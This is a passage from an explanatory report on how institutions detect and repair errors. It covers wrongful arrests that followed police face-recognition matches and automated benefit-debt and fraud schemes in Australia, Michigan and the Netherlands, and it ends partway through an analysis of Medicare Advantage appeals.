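Her alibi had been raised by 5 October, when a motion cited in the ACLU's letter asked a court to let an alibi witness testify remotely. The letter gives the motion the same docket number as the case that ended on 13 December. If that number is right, the alibi was in that court's file for almost ten weeks before prosecutors ended the case. Prosecutors used *nolle prosequi*, a decision not to pursue a case, for the first dismissal. It does not declare the defendant innocent, so it gives another county little reason to drop its own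 case.

The ACLU represents Williams, so this is one side's account. But it is based largely on the memo, the email, the charging papers and the court dockets, and it gives precise dates.

### Angela Lipps's 163 days

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake military ID withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran a face search, which pointed to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. A Fargo detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driver's license and social media photos. He wrote in the charging document that her facial features, body type and hair matched, according to a WDAY News report reposted by the forum user rainwall. Lipps says nobody from the department called her.

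ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports, citing Lipps's later lawsuit, that the photo used in the facial recognition search came from the fake ID and not from the bank's cameras. Lipps says that her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on video. A search on an ID photo can at best identify the person in the photo, who may not be the person carrying the fake card. The software may therefore have worked correctly, and the error may have been police assuming that the two were the same woman.

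US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July. News reports differ on whether she spent four, five or six months in jail. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) gives the police department's own dates, which can settle how long she was held.

| Period in 2025 | Where Lipps was | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July to 30 October | Jail in Tennessee | 108 |
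| 30 October to 5 December | Jail in Fargo, before the police say they knew | 36 |
| 5 to 24 December | Jail in Fargo, after a detective knew | 19 |
| **Total** | | **163** |

She was released on 23 December, when the detective and the prosecutors decided to drop the case, according to the police timeline, or on Christmas Eve, according to the lawsuit. Either way, she was held for a little over five months.

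It is harder to say how much of that time the false match caused. According to ABC News, the lawsuit itself states that Tennessee held Lipps for several months while resolving alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated matter. The Fargo warrant would probably have kept her in jail anyway, because she was ineligible for bail as a fugitive, according to FindLaw. But without the probation matter, she might have reached Fargo sooner. The match clearly caused the 55 days in North Dakota, where a court set bond at $100,000, which she could not pay.

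The case ended quickly once someone looked into it. On 12 December, Lipps's lawyer told prosecutors that he had evidence in her favor. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that her bank records showed purchases in Tennessee, including cigarettes, at the time of the thefts. A detective interviewed her a week later, and the prosecutors dropped the charges four days after that. The prosecutors' office had known since 30 October that Lipps was in custody, but the police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his department first learned of it on 5 December, 144 days after she was arrested on its warrant.

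Zibolski at first defended the investigation, saying that prosecutors had reviewed it and that a judge had found probable cause and authorized extradition. This is true, but the prosecutors and the judge relied on the detective's account. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Lipps alleges that the detective did not disclose that the match came from the fake ID or that such matches need independent support. She also says that the West Fargo police thought the result insufficient for charges. If she is right, that warning was lost when the match passed between the two neighboring departments.

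Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Zibolski conceded there were "steps we overlooked" and described a new process in which a supervisor could ask for more work before a case goes to prosecutors. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use*, a chapter of its policy manual, requires officers to record search requests in their reports. Lipps alleges that the department had no such policy when it investigated her.

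### The known wrongful arrests

When Williams's case became public in April 2026, Yu and Wessler counted her as the fourteenth person US police had wrongly arrested because of a face match. Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was not on their list, brings the total to at least fifteen. The table shows all of them except Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, whom Phoenix police arrested in October 2024, and Beau Burgess, whom Orlando police arrested in August 2025. Most of the jail times for earlier cases come from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The New Yorker* and the Detroit press.

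| Person | Police behind the case | Arrest | Time in jail | Evidence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | Feb. 2019 | 10 days | Receipt from a town 30 miles away |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | About 3 days | Tattooed arms |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | Jan. 2020 | 30 hours | Did not look like the man on video |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | June 2021 | 177 days | Alibi witnesses in Oklahoma |
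| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | Aug. 2021 | 16–17 months | Video of police steering the witness |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 | 9 days | Physical differences; the person who identified him took it back |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Nov. 2022 | 6 days | Physical differences |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Feb. 2023 | 11 hours | Visibly pregnant |
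| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | Sept. 2023 | Under a day | Fingerprints |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Aug. 2024 | – | Over 300 miles away |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky | 2024 | – | Not at the bank |
| Trevis Williams | New York City | April 2025 | Over 2 days | Phone location; 8 inches taller than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 | 163 days | Bank records |

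The median of the eleven known jail times is six days, but the mean is about 80 because Gatlin, Kimberlee Williams and Lipps account for roughly 96% of the days. Gatlin was held about three times as long as Lipps, and Williams was held two weeks longer than Lipps, although Lipps's lawyer told reporters that Lipps's was probably the longest AI-related wrongful detention in US history.

Arrest on an out-of-state warrant seems to make a long detention more likely, but Reid, whom Georgia police arrested on a Louisiana warrant, was free after six days. His family paid for lawyers in both states, who sent photos and videos to the Louisiana authorities. Lipps had comparably strong evidence in her bank records, but it reached the detective only after five months. How long someone is held probably depends less on how good the evidence is than on how soon a lawyer can get it to someone who can drop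 the case.

In several of these cases, police also had evidence against the match before the arrest. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away when a man tried to lure a child from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that police used the match as key evidence against that alibi. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the image, license-plate-reader results, his distance from the scene and physical differences. In Woodbridge, police arrested Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

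### What fifteen cases can and cannot show

These cases show that a false match can get past a detective, a prosecutor and a judge and keep someone in jail for months. We can't tell how often this happens, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow.

Two partial figures allow a rough estimate of how many arrests have followed police face searches. New York's police commissioner wrote in 2019 that detectives had requested 7,024 face searches the year before, leading to 998 arrests, or about one for every seven searches. In 2023, the head of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software. At New York's rate, those searches would have led to about 140,000 arrests. The known cases are consistent with one in 10,000 of those arrests being wrongful, which would mean 14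 wrongful arrests and a public list that might be nearly complete. They are also consistent with a rate of one in 100, which would mean 1,400 wrongful arrests, of which the public would have heard of about 1%.

The list is almost certainly incomplete. Defendants may not learn that police used the software, because charging papers like those in Williams's case don't mention it. Her case took almost five years to become public. Someone released after one night may never talk to a lawyer or a reporter. Others may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. Parks told *The New York Times* that he had considered a plea because he feared ten years in prison if he lost at trial.

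Long detentions are more likely to make the news, so the mean of 80 days probably overstates the typical case. The list also overrepresents people with unusually good alibis, such as Lipps, who could prove she was in another state. An equally innocent person who lived near the bank and was home alone that afternoon might have no way to prove it.

Police credit face recognition software with solving crimes that might otherwise have gone unsolved. In 2018, Maryland police used it to identify a man who had shot five people dead at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper and would not give his name. They already had him in custody, so they did not rely on the search as evidence that he was the gunman. A face search can also produce a suspect when police have only a video of a stranger, and careful detectives can then look for fingerprints or phone records.

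Older methods also lead to errors. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to roughly two-thirds of the convictions that the Innocence Project, a legal charity, has helped overturn with DNA evidence. Face searches could reduce wrongful arrests overall if they replaced weaker leads, but that depends on police treating a match as a starting point. In most of these fifteen cases, police stopped investigating soon after the match. To learn whether the software reduces wrongful arrests, researchers would have to compare similar crimes investigated with and without it, and a list of known failures doesn't allow that comparison.

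### Rules on using a match as evidence

The most common rule is that a face match is only a lead. The ACLU says police had received such a warning in most of the known wrongful arrests. The rule requires more evidence but doesn't specify what kind, so a detective who compares the two photos himself can believe he has followed it.

Detroit adopted more specific rules in 2024 to settle Robert Williams's lawsuit. Police there may not request an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. Before they hold a lineup, they also need independent, reliable evidence of guilt beyond a resemblance, such as a phone record that places the suspect at the scene.

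A similar rule in Indiana state law bars police from holding a lineup with a suspect they identified through face recognition unless other evidence also suggests that the person committed the crime. This would help in cases like Woodruff's, but it covers only lineups. The detectives in the Kimberlee Williams and Lipps cases compared the photos themselves, so the law might not have prevented either arrest. The ACLU wants Montgomery County to apply Detroit's standard to photo comparisons by officers as well.

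Under such rules, police who have only a face match and one witness must find other evidence before they can show the witness a photo, so some guilty people may escape. The loss is smaller than it seems, though, because a lineup built around a look-alike adds very little evidence.

Rules also need to cover searches by outsiders. Maryland's 2024 law prevents police from treating a match alone as probable cause, but the ACLU of Maryland criticizes it for not specifying what further investigation they must do. Montgomery County's policy regulates searches by its own staff but does not mention searches by banks or other outsiders, and Williams became a suspect through such a search. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the match in Reno came from a casino. The officer who arrested Killinger later testified that the arrest needed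 corroboration and should never have happened, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have gone further and banned police use of face recognition. This prevents false matches from their own searches, but also useful ones.

### The Osorio ruling

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The newsletter article *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) says the face search returned two different men, Osorio and someone with a Facebook profile. A detective arrested Osorio, and the article says Osorio's lawsuit does not explain why the detective chose him. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in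 Kentucky, allowed Osorio to sue the detective.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith found the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He also saw good reason to think no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage of the suit, Meredith denied the detective *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The detective denies wrongdoing.

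The ruling lets the case continue, but it does not decide whether Osorio's allegations are true, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow it. It also leaves open what counts as corroboration. A detective like the one in Fargo could argue that he corroborated the match by comparing the photos. If courts accept that argument, the ruling will protect few people, because officers nearly always look at the photos. The part about the warrant may prove more useful, because a judge who learns that a search returned two different men can ask why the detective chose one of them.

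### After release

Lipps left jail on a winter day in Fargo with no coat, phone or identification. KVRR's *ACLU says police need to put in more work to their investigations* reports that the head of a local nonprofit gave her clothes, paid for a hotel and drove her to Chicago to meet her boyfriend. Lipps had lost her home, car and dog because she could not pay her bills from jail. She is suing Fargo and the detective for $10 million.

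Prosecutors dismissed the charges against Lipps *without prejudice*, so they can bring them again. In March 2026, Zibolski apologized to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open, although police had already arrested someone else. Lipps's lawyers asked for a specific statement that she had no part in the fraud, and by September they had not received one (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). Her detention lasted 163 days, but the error has lasted longer because the institution that made it has not fully withdrawn the accusation.

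Kimberlee Williams lost her job because of the arrest and took months to find stable work again. By the time the ACLU wrote to the police in 2026, the deadline for a malicious prosecution claim had passed. She was asking for an apology and policy changes.

Dropping charges doesn't automatically erase an arrest record. In many places, the person has to ask a court to seal or expunge it, and private background-check companies may already hold copies. An arrest usually produces a mugshot too. The software matched the man at the Kentucky bank to an old booking photo of Osorio, and Maryland police confirmed their suspicion of Williams with photos from an earlier arrest. If police leave the photo from a wrongful arrest in the database, a later search can return that innocent person again.

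## When the error is in the rule: benefit debts and fraud findings

A faulty benefit rule keeps producing wrong decisions even after one person wins an appeal, whereas prosecutors can end a case built on a false face match by dropping it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used such a rule from 2015 to 2019. Government lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality before it began, and it continued despite hundreds of successful appeals.

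### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had the fortnightly earnings that recipients reported, while the tax office had only the annual total reported by each employer. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the program divided the annual total by 26 and looked for fortnights in which the result was higher than the person had reported. The department then asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

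Suppose Lena earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits from January to June and truthfully reports no income. The program spreads her pay over the whole tax year:

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

The program finds A$13,000 in income that she seems to have hidden during her 13 fortnights on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the program calculates that she was overpaid A$450 each fortnight and bills her for A$5,850, none of which she owes.

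Lena's reports and the tax office's total are both correct. The error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount all year. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. But Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the later public inquiry, wrote for Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The example assumes that Lena's employer reported her pay as covering the full year. If the employer had given the dates she worked, the program could have spread the money over those months only.

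The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) explains that before Robodebt, staff seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Robodebt made it routine. An internal departmental analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have ruled out averaging as the only evidence for a debt.

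### Warnings from 2014 to 2017

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefit law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that debts based on "annual smoothing" might not comply with the legislation, and in January 2015 its officials told Human Services that the plan needed a change in the law. Human Services responded by deleting the references to averaging from its brief to the minister. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the proposal, which included an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change.

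The Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately misled Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that he had intentionally misled Social Services officers as they prepared the proposal. Withnell told the Royal Commission that he had understood the legal advice throughout. Someone who could have acted therefore knew of the fault before the program produced its first debt, so the detection lag was zero, but the containment lag was more than four years.

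Frontline staff noticed the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisor in early 2016 and wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, in January 2017. By then the press had reported many complaints, and the acting head had just asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped that request.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was also investigating. Social Services first withheld its 2014 advice from the Ombudsman's office, then sent it with a contradictory new opinion and the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process. In April 2017 the Ombudsman published a report that accepted the scheme as lawful, largely on the word of Social Services. Both departments then cited the report as if it were independent evidence that the scheme was lawful.

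The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and the former minister, Scott Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it did not have enough admissible evidence for a criminal case.

### Winning an appeal without changing the rule

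People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal. Its manager of appeals later accepted that this amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) quotes an email in which a colleague worried that leaving such a ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box."

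The department cancelled the debt in question but went on averaging other people's incomes for another 32 months. *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten's ministerial statement to parliament, reports 424 tribunal cases against the method. The scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people, so there was roughly one case for every thousand of them.

Rulings at the tribunal's first level bound Human Services only in the case at hand, and the tribunal did not publish them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that an appeal to the second level would have made the cases public. By not appealing its losses, the department avoided a ruling that other recipients and their lawyers could read. It did not follow the first-level rulings either. An agency arguably need not rewrite a national program whenever one tribunal member disagrees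 with it, but if it thinks the member is wrong, it can appeal and get the question settled.

Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. Deanna Amato sued there in June. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that the government had tried in both cases to avoid a judgment on averaging. Cancelling a debt helps the person who sued, but it can also remove the dispute a court needs in order to rule on the method.

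In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion on averaging that cast doubt on the scheme. The department paid the bill but never had it finalized. In March 2019 the government's own solicitors thought Masterton had good prospects of winning and recommended asking senior counsel about the scheme as a whole. Human Services took five months to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, whose opinion arrived on 24 September.

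The opinion was that averaging did not comply with the law. The head of the department passed it to the minister on 29 October and to Social Services on 7 November. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. Later that month it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared her debt invalid with the government's consent.

### Refunds and compensation

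In 2020 the government cancelled the debts based on averaging and began refunding what people had paid. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion and says the government pursued about 381,000 people for almost A$752 million of that.

Compensation took much longer. An early class action settled for A$112 million, which did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says the payments are due before the end of 2026. Someone who received a false debt in 2015 may have had a refund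 after five years but will have waited 11 years for this compensation.

The new evidence probably explains much of the difference between the two settlements. A person who sued in 2019 could show that the debt was wrong, but showing how much officials had known took an inquiry with access to internal emails.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Robodebt produced debts, but Michigan's unemployment agency went further and had a computer decide that people had committed fraud. From October 2013, its US$47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claims with other records and issued fraud findings and repayment demands.

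Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes lawsuits alleging that MiDAS relied on flawed assumptions. If an employer reported that a worker had quit and the worker reported being laid off, the system accepted the employer's version, which made the worker ineligible. The penalty for fraud was four times the benefits, on top of repayment. A worker who had received US$3,000 would owe US$15,000 before interest.

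Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports on records that the *Detroit Free Press* obtained. The records suggest that the system often accused people without the necessary information because of a fault in importing data. No one was actively checking its findings.

As in Australia, the appeals showed that something was wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the fraud finding survived in only 8% of them. This alone doesn't show that the other findings were wrong, since innocent people may be more likely to appeal. But the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give people adequate notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. Many innocent people were therefore probably among those who had not appealed.

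The agency's own reviews confirmed this. It first re-examined 22,427 automated findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency ultimately reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 findings against people who had never appealed.

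The 70% figure is lower partly because the final review included cases that staff had handled. According to a breakdown later published in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. Staff seem to have stopped many errors, but the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped, because they may have received different kinds of cases. The figures cover only fraud, so some of the people the agency cleared may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

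State officials initially defended MiDAS, saying it was saving money, speeding up claims and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). The fully automated findings ended in August 2015, and FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) says the agency promised that fall to have employees double-check the results. The agency took until August 2017 to finish reviewing the old findings and announce US$20.8 million in refunds.

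Refunds did not compensate people for bankruptcies or lost homes. Workers had sued for damages in 2015, and the state argued that they had missed a six-month deadline. An appeals court agreed in 2017, but Michigan's Supreme Court revived the case in 2019 and ruled in 2022 that people could claim damages. The state settled for US$20 million that October. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* describes a hearing at which a state lawyer disclosed that MiDAS had also re-examined claims going back another six years. Some people had to answer accusations about money they had received long before the system existed.

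### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes, and officials examined those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch privacy regulator concluded in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

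The model selected files, and an all-or-nothing rule determined how much parents had to repay. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers €10,000. A mother must pay the other €2,000 but can prove that she paid only €1,500. A proportionate recovery would take back a few hundred euros, but the tax administration reclaimed the full €10,000 in such cases. If the same gap appeared in several years, she could owe tens of thousands of euros.

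Officials were also quick to treat parents as cheats. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament, lists five actions by officials that can show bias against a parent: stopping payments without assessing the individual case, asking for far too many documents, running "zero tolerance" investigations, failing to request papers they knew were missing, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

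Dutch parents who appealed had a different problem from Robodebt's victims. For years the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing rule, so parents who challenged the rule itself generally lost. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the law had never required full recovery. Until then, an official who checked past appeals for signs of trouble would mostly have been reassured.

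In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, had already written in an internal memo that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. Palmen later became the minister in charge of the repair operation and signed the 2026 letter.

About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the government's Officiële bekendmakingen. Many have received a basic payment, but those with larger losses must make a second claim. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000. It aims to have compensated everyone financially by the end of 2027.

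That target looks doubtful. One official route was so slow that the remaining cases would have taken another ten to twenty years, so the ministry is moving parents to two faster routes. In its first half-year, the ministry's new MijnHerstel route dealt with just over 500 parents, about 75 of whom had signed a settlement. The other route, run by a foundation, had about 7,250 open requests and would have to close about 400 a month to meet the target. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. One member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, complained that 1,900 full-time staff would have finished within a year if each had helped one parent a week.

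The operation also has to choose between speed and accuracy. It gave parents the benefit of the doubt when old files were incomplete, to avoid repeating the original injustice. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, partly because the tax administration could not show that it had once written to them. The Ministerie van Financiën rejects that figure. It says the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. It also says a proper check would mean assessing everyone again, which it has ruled out because it promised parents certainty. However, parents who want an individual calculation of their losses must again show that the benefit decision caused those losses.

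### Four dates for each scheme

| Scheme | Start | First internal warning | Stop | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mid-2015 | Late 2014 | Nov. 2019 | Refunds from 2020; latest compensation due by end of 2026 |
| MiDAS | Oct. 2013 | Unclear; public criticism and lawsuits by 2015 | Aug. 2015 | Refunds from 2017; damages settlement in 2022 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2005 (recovery rule); 2013 (risk model) | March 2017 at the latest | Oct. 2019 (recovery rule); 2020 (risk model) | From 2020; target end of 2027 |

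In all three cases, repair has taken, or will take, at least seven years from the stop date. The stop dates are also inexact. The Australian government kept parts of Robodebt running until June 2020, and a Michigan worker with an old fraud finding could still lose a tax refund because of it after August 2015.

### How much of the harm came from software

Very little of the error in Robodebt came from a malfunction, since the program did the division correctly. Human Services had already used averaging in a manual version of the scheme from July 2015, a year before the online system went live. In early 2017 it added a manual step before any averaging, but the debts remained unlawful. The software mainly allowed the scheme to reach more people, since staff checking pay slips by hand could not have reached 433,000. The other causes were policy and management failures, including the decisions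 to hide averaging from Cabinet and to continue after the warnings.

Software was a larger part of the problem in Michigan. Importing incomplete data was a technical fault, and the findings made without staff involvement were wrong about twice as often as the others. But managers chose to let the system issue fraud findings that nobody had checked, and the law set the fines. Steve Gray, who exposed problems with MiDAS as an advocate before running the agency, also blamed earlier policy. He told Bridge Michigan that the low share of jobless people who qualified for benefits was "baked into the system."

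The Dutch model mainly affected which families were harmed. It used nationality, which exposed some groups to more investigations than others. How much each family lost depended on the recovery rule and on the officials who applied it. If the tax administration had picked the same number of files at random, it would have investigated different parents, but many would still have had to repay everything because of a small gap in their records.

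These are rough judgments, because no inquiry has divided the losses into percentages. They suggest that replacing the software would not have ended either Robodebt or the Dutch scandal, even if the replacement were a more capable AI system that followed the same rule. Such a system might have helped people detect the error, though, because an analysis of all 424 tribunal cases could have shown that they concerned one method.

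### Why institutions keep going

Money is the simplest explanation in the Australian case. The government had budgeted for Robodebt to save A$4.77 billion as part of its plan to return to balance, so stopping the scheme would have left a budget gap that ministers had to fill. The scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million before the 2026 settlement. The forecast had overestimated how many debts there were and how large they would be.

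Ministers described the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. Alan Tudge, the responsible minister in 2017, believed that Cabinet's decision obliged him to carry it out. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission responded that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister. Recovering real overpayments is a legitimate aim, and some of the people who received letters did owe money, which is a reason to check their actual fortnightly pay.

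Officials had a reason not to seek legal advice, because an agency that admits its method is unlawful may have to refund everyone. A written opinion also makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew. The Royal Commission inferred that the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, did not recommend independent advice because senior executives did not want to receive it. Musolino said that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available at the time. Officials also described averaging as a "last resort" and a long-standing practice. According to the Goulburn Post, a senior manager told the inquiry that the department thought it could rely on tax data when it could not reach an employer. These arguments do not answer the legal objection, because the best available evidence may still be too weak to prove a debt.

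In March 2019 the department's new head, Renée Leon, persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section on legality from a follow-up report, arguing that it could influence the court in Masterton's case. The Royal Commission thought the real purpose was to avoid scrutiny, though it found no bad faith in Leon's later delays. Waiting made the eventual bill larger. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government's response to the inquiry, notes that the scheme targeted most of its victims after early 2017, when the warnings were already public.

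Agencies also handle complaints one at a time. An officer who receives a tribunal ruling has to decide whether to appeal that case, and cancelling one debt is cheaper than defending it. Unless someone has the job of comparing rulings, an agency can close the files on 424 losses without anyone noticing the pattern. The Royal Commission found the same case-by-case handling after several people with alleged debts died by suicide. The deaths may have led to reviews of the individual files, but neither department reviewed the whole scheme.

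This explanation has limits, because the pattern did reach the top of the legal division. Musolino received summaries of the tribunal rulings in April and May 2017. The Royal Commission attributed the inaction to a culture in which staff did not feel able to question the scheme's foundations. Its recommendations include a system for bringing significant rulings to senior officials and a three-month limit for either finalizing draft legal advice or recording why it wasn't finalized.

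Making recipients prove that a debt was wrong also hid errors. Human Services used to ask employers for pay details when the records disagreed. The 2014 proposal presented the new process as a way to spare employers this paperwork, so recipients had to find the evidence instead. Debts went back to 2010–11, so people had to look for pay slips from jobs they had left years earlier. Dutch parents faced a similar demand for old childcare receipts, and Britain's HMRC later asked parents to prove that they had not left the country.

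When people don't answer, the agency can mistake their silence for agreement. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond. If the department wrote to 100 people who owed nothing, and 40 sent proof while the other 60 never replied, it would cancel 40 inquiries and raise 60 debts. Its statistics would then show that 60% of its letters had uncovered an overpayment, even though no one had been overpaid.

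The department published such a statistic, reporting that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, and the department correctly objected that a letter was only a request for information. The larger problem was that the 80% included people against whom the only evidence of a debt was an average they had failed to disprove.

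## Appeals: who uses them, how long they take and what they fix

People who never answered a Robodebt letter could end up with a debt they did not owe. Similarly, a wrong decision that nobody appeals normally stands until the institution finds the error itself. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, patients and their doctors appeal only about one denial in nine.

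Suppose Walter, an 81-year-old with a Medicare Advantage plan, is getting daily physiotherapy in a nursing facility after breaking his hip. His file wrongly lists him as able to climb stairs alone, because someone copied a note from before the accident. The insurer concludes he could have therapy at home and stops paying for the facility.

To reverse this, Walter has to receive a notice, understand the reason, gather evidence, file an appeal, wait, win, and get the insurer to carry out the decision. If the notice goes to his empty house, he won't get past the first step. If the notice says only that he no longer meets the criteria, he may send proof that his hip still hurts, when he needs a physiotherapist's statement about the stairs. Even if he wins, the insurer can send a new notice a week later if it decides he has since recovered.

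Under federal rules, Walter must get the notice at least two days before coverage ends, and he has until noon on the day before it ends to appeal. An outside reviewer then generally decides within about a day of getting the records. If Walter loses, he pays for any days he stayed after coverage ended.

The notice may not tell him much. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing by the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, says that patients in Walter's position get a standard notice that coverage is ending, and that they get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. Walter would therefore have to appeal before finding out about the stairs. He could appeal just to see the reasons, but only if he knew this was possible and did it within a day or so.

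Patients have more time to appeal when the treatment has not started. Insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment in advance. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven days to decide a standard request, half the previous limit, and 72 hours for an urgent one. The patient then has 65 days to appeal, and the insurer has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. If the insurer upholds its denial, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer.

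### How many denials appeals reverse

A simple formula gives the share of errors that appeals correct:

share of errors corrected = share of people notified × share of those who appeal × share of appeals that succeed.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organization, has the figures for the last two terms. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The 11.5% is a share of all denials, including any where the notice never arrived, so the first term is already in it:

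0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or 9.3%.

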